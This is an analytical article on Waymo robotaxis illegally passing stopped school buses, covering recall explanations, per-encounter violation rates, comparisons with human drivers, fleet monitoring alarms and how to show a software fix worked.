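The test also has to include the remote staff. In an invented example, the car asks for help at 1 stopped bus in 50, and the staff wrongly tell it to proceed 1 time in 100. The car would then illegally pass 2 buses in 10,000, twice the illustrative target, even if its recognition were perfect. To show that the staff are wrong at most 1 time in 200, the company would need them to answer 598 staged questions without a mistake, mixed in with real work so that they don't know which are tests. A second opinion would help less than it seems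 to, because both workers would be looking at the same picture.

### Different causes for similar incidents

Waymo gave a different explanation for the behaviour it recalled in its recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed not to hold up priority vehicles, which include school buses. After a software release in August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path. The car had recognised the bus, so a better detector would not have helped.

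The table compares this with other incidents.

| Incident | Explanation so far | Test that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, 22 September | Waymo says the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle | Staged approaches from side streets, with the hidden sign counted as a miss |
| Behaviour in the recall | The planner moved the car out of another vehicle's way | Closed-loop test that continues after the car has stopped |
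| Austin cars that passed one stop arm and halted beside the bus | Under investigation | Perhaps a recognition test, since late recognition would look like this |
| Austin, 12 January | Wrong answer from a remote worker, probable cause still open | Test that includes the remote staff |

ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* reports Waymo's explanation of the Atlanta case. The explanation is not conclusive, because the car had stopped next to a school bus at the kerb, and a careful driver would assume that children might be getting off.

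The dates also suggest that Austin's 19 violations had more than one cause. The violations began in August, but Waymo did not install the faulty release widely until mid-September. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, the earliest from 25 September. The other violations may have had a different cause, or Waymo may have failed to link them to the fault.

### What the counts can support

Waymo says its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week across the country, Education Week (2026) reported. Dividing Austin's 1.5 violations a week by that number would not give a valid rate, because the violations are from Austin alone and the encounters are nationwide. The next table divides Austin's count by three invented numbers of encounters.

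| Encounters counted | Number a week | Violations per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| All school buses, whole country | 3,000 | 5 |
| All school buses, Austin only | 300 | 50 |
| Stopped buses with the arm out, Austin only | 60 | 250 |

Only the last row gives the rate we want, which is how often the car drives past a bus when the law requires it to wait. That rate is 50 times the one in the first row. The bus cameras can't supply the missing denominator, the number of stopped school buses each car encountered, if they save only footage of vehicles that break the law. NHTSA asked Waymo for this number in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

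The count of violations is incomplete too. Los Angeles's school district has no documented violations, but that is reassuring only if somebody there was checking video. Calculating a usable rate requires a complete count of violations, a count of encounters with stopped buses on the same streets and dates, and a record of which software each car was running.

The Austin counts also can't show whether the November update worked. By mid-January, after about six school weeks, the district had recorded five more violations. If the update had changed nothing and violations had continued at the old rate of 1.5 a week, we would expect nine, but we would still see five or fewer about 12% of the time.

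But the update may also have worked perfectly. If the fault caused 12 of the first 19 violations and the update removed it completely, the other causes would still produce an average of about 3.4 violations in six weeks. With that average, five or more would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

NHTSA found that most of the incidents came after the remedy, but this is similarly ambiguous, because far more time has passed since the remedy than passed between the faulty release and the remedy. If, for example, there were 30 incidents in the 10 school weeks before the remedy and 40 in the 30 school weeks after it, most would have come afterwards even though the weekly rate fell by more than half. The finding is still important because it suggests that the remedy did not end the violations.

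Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March could be the best evidence of improvement so far. There were about 20 school weeks between April and early November. If Austin's cameras and Waymo's service both continued as before, no violations in that time would put the rate below 0.15 a week, a tenth of the original rate, with 95% confidence. NHTSA and Waymo could then both be right, with most of the incidents falling between November and March. But an independent party should check that the district was still reviewing video and issuing citations, and that Waymo's cars were still driving past the district's buses.

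### A fair comparison with human drivers

Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. Waymo accounted for 24 of more than 7,000 violations in Austin, or about 0.34%, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Waymo did better than people only if its cars made up more than 0.34% of the vehicles that had to stop for a bus. At a share of 0.1%, its cars would have been more than three times as likely as other vehicles to break the law, and at 1%, about a third as likely.

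The comparison should use the same streets and hours, because a bus is easier to pass on a five-lane road than on a narrow street. It should also account for position in traffic, since the first car to reach a bus has to decide whether to stop, while the cars behind it may have no room to pass. The fairest approach would be to film every vehicle that reaches a sample of stopped buses and compare only those with room to pass.

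About 98% of the drivers cited in Austin did not get a second citation, while Waymo got 24 citations. Waymo's record looks much worse because all cars with the same software are in effect one driver, but that driver also passes far more school buses than any person does. Repeat citations are some evidence of how quickly the company corrects a fault, but they can't replace a rate per encounter with a school bus.

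Even a fair comparison would not settle whether the cars are good enough. Human drivers commit thousands of violations in a single school district, so doing better than they do is not a demanding standard. Waymo says nobody has been injured and the cars' ability to detect and avoid pedestrians was unaffected. That lowers the risk of each violation, but the cars still have to obey the law.

### Supervised cars

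NHTSA has also opened inquiries into Tesla's driver-assistance software over traffic-law violations and driving in reduced visibility. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* mentions 58 incident reports behind an investigation of Tesla's self-driving technology. This count is even harder to interpret than Waymo's because a driver who brakes in time prevents an incident, so the number of reports depends on how attentive the drivers are as well as how good the software is.

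To estimate the software's miss rate, Tesla would have to count the times a driver braked for a stop sign the software had not reported, and work out what the software would have done if the driver had not braked. To estimate the rate in reduced visibility, it would also need the number of encounters in fog, low sun and darkness.

### Noticing failures in service

The earlier example fleet of 1,000 cars has 30,000 sign encounters a day, so at the illustrative target it would miss about three signs daily. People can't watch every recording, so software has to pick out the likely failures. Several signals are useful for this, and each misses different kinds of failure.

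The car saves a clip whenever it passes a mapped stop sign that its cameras did not detect. If 1 mapped sign in 1,000 no longer exists, this produces 30 false leads a day alongside the three real misses, and a reviewer can check all 33 clips in about an hour. The comparison must use the cameras' output before the software combines it with the map, or the two will nearly always match. This method can't find missed school buses or hand-held signs, because they aren't on the map.

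The car records late braking, meaning every stop at a sign that needed more than gentle braking. Late recognition should be more common than a complete miss, so a problem may show up in these records first. If the fleet normally has 30 late stops a day, a rise to 60 is obvious within a day, while a rise from three misses to six could be chance. But these records don't include complete misses, because a car that never recognises the sign doesn't brake for it.

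To find cases where the car moved off too early, slower software at the company checks, for every stopped school bus, whether the stop arm was still out when the car drove on. This check would catch both the recalled behaviour and the incident of 12 January, without anyone having to guess the cause beforehand. It fails if neither the car nor the slower software detects the bus.

School districts, police and other drivers report failures that the car's own software misses. Their reports can also be used to measure how well the company's monitoring works. If bus cameras record 20 violations and the company had already found 15 of them itself, its monitoring finds roughly three-quarters of violations. If the monitoring works equally well elsewhere, finding 30 violations there would suggest that about 40 occurred. NHTSA asked Waymo how it first learned of each incident, which is the information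 needed for this calculation.

These signals do not replace the small random sample of encounters described earlier.

### When to act

On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring picked up the first event that the company later linked to the fault. Waymo decided on the software change 38 days later and finished installing it 18 days after that. All 12 citations it linked to the fault date from those eight weeks. Its engineers identified the fault in October, while analysing a rise in how often its cars passed school buses, so the monitoring worked to some extent. But the cars kept driving past school buses in the meantime.

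A company can shorten this delay by deciding in advance how many failures will trigger action. In the fleet of 1,000 cars, with three misses expected a day, it could use two alarms:

| Alarm | False alarms if nothing has changed | If the miss rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more misses in a day | About one in two and a half years | Goes off after 12 days on average |
| 36 or more misses in a week | About one in ten years | 84% chance of going off in any week |

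The daily alarm is for sudden failures. If an update makes the miss rate ten times worse, the alarm will almost certainly go off on the first day. The weekly alarm detects smaller changes better. Both calculations assume that misses are unrelated, so the company should also count misses by location. Ten misses at one junction probably mean that a hedge has grown over the sign, and the company should have it trimmed before replacing the neural network.

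One confirmed case of a car driving past a school bus's stop arm while a child is crossing is enough reason to restrict the service without waiting for a statistical alarm. The restriction should last until engineers understand the cause, but it need not cover the whole city. Austin's lawyers asked for one of just over eight hours a day, but a company with the district's bus timetable could instead avoid the streets where buses are due to stop.

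Waymo has imposed similar restrictions elsewhere. After problems around road works in 2026, it restricted motorway driving before it knew the causes, according to a recall notice filed with NHTSA. It began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to motorways on 25 June. In November, it again suspended driverless motorway rides across the country after further incidents, including one in a construction zone (FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix*). That incident may have had a different cause, but the second suspension shows why a company should keep counting incidents after lifting a restriction.

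### Showing that a fix worked

Engineers usually start by running the new software on the recorded failures. Even if it handles all 12 correctly, the failure rate in similar cases could still be as high as 22%. For the recalled behaviour, they would also need a closed-loop test, because the error was a decision to move.

The number of new encounters needed depends on the claim being made. The next table uses the invented rate of 250 violations in 10,000 encounters with stopped buses, and an assumed 600 such encounters per school week across the whole fleet.

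| Claim, with 95% confidence | Encounters needed without a violation | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is lower than before | 119 | About one school day |
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5 school weeks |
| At most 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 50 school weeks |

A company could therefore learn within days that a fix has helped, but it would need more than a school year to prove that the fix meets the illustrative target. In its recall notice, Waymo described the validation of its update as successful but didn't give a number of encounters, so we can't tell which row of this table, if any, "successful" refers to.

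Staged tests can fill part of the gap. Austin's school district has already let Waymo collect data on its buses' light patterns, and the same buses could stop repeatedly on a closed road while cars approach from every direction. A hundred approaches a day would produce 2,995 encounters in six weeks, and the tests could run during the holidays if necessary. But repeated encounters with a few buses would be weaker evidence than the same number in traffic.

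Comparing the weeks before and after an update can also mislead. Companies tend to act after an unusually bad month, and the next month will probably be better even if the fix does nothing. Holidays, new routes and a growing fleet change the number of incidents too. Comparing the old and new software over the same weeks avoids these problems, but a company should not leave a known fault in half its cars to do so. It can instead run the old version in shadow mode, without control of the car, and record when that version would have driven past a stopped school bus.

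The company should also report the result separately for each cause. If a fault in the planner caused 60% of the violations, and a hidden stop arm or a wrong answer from a remote worker caused the rest, fixing the planner completely would still leave 40% of the violations. The engineers could then truthfully report that their fix had worked even though the school district was still recording cars driving past its buses.
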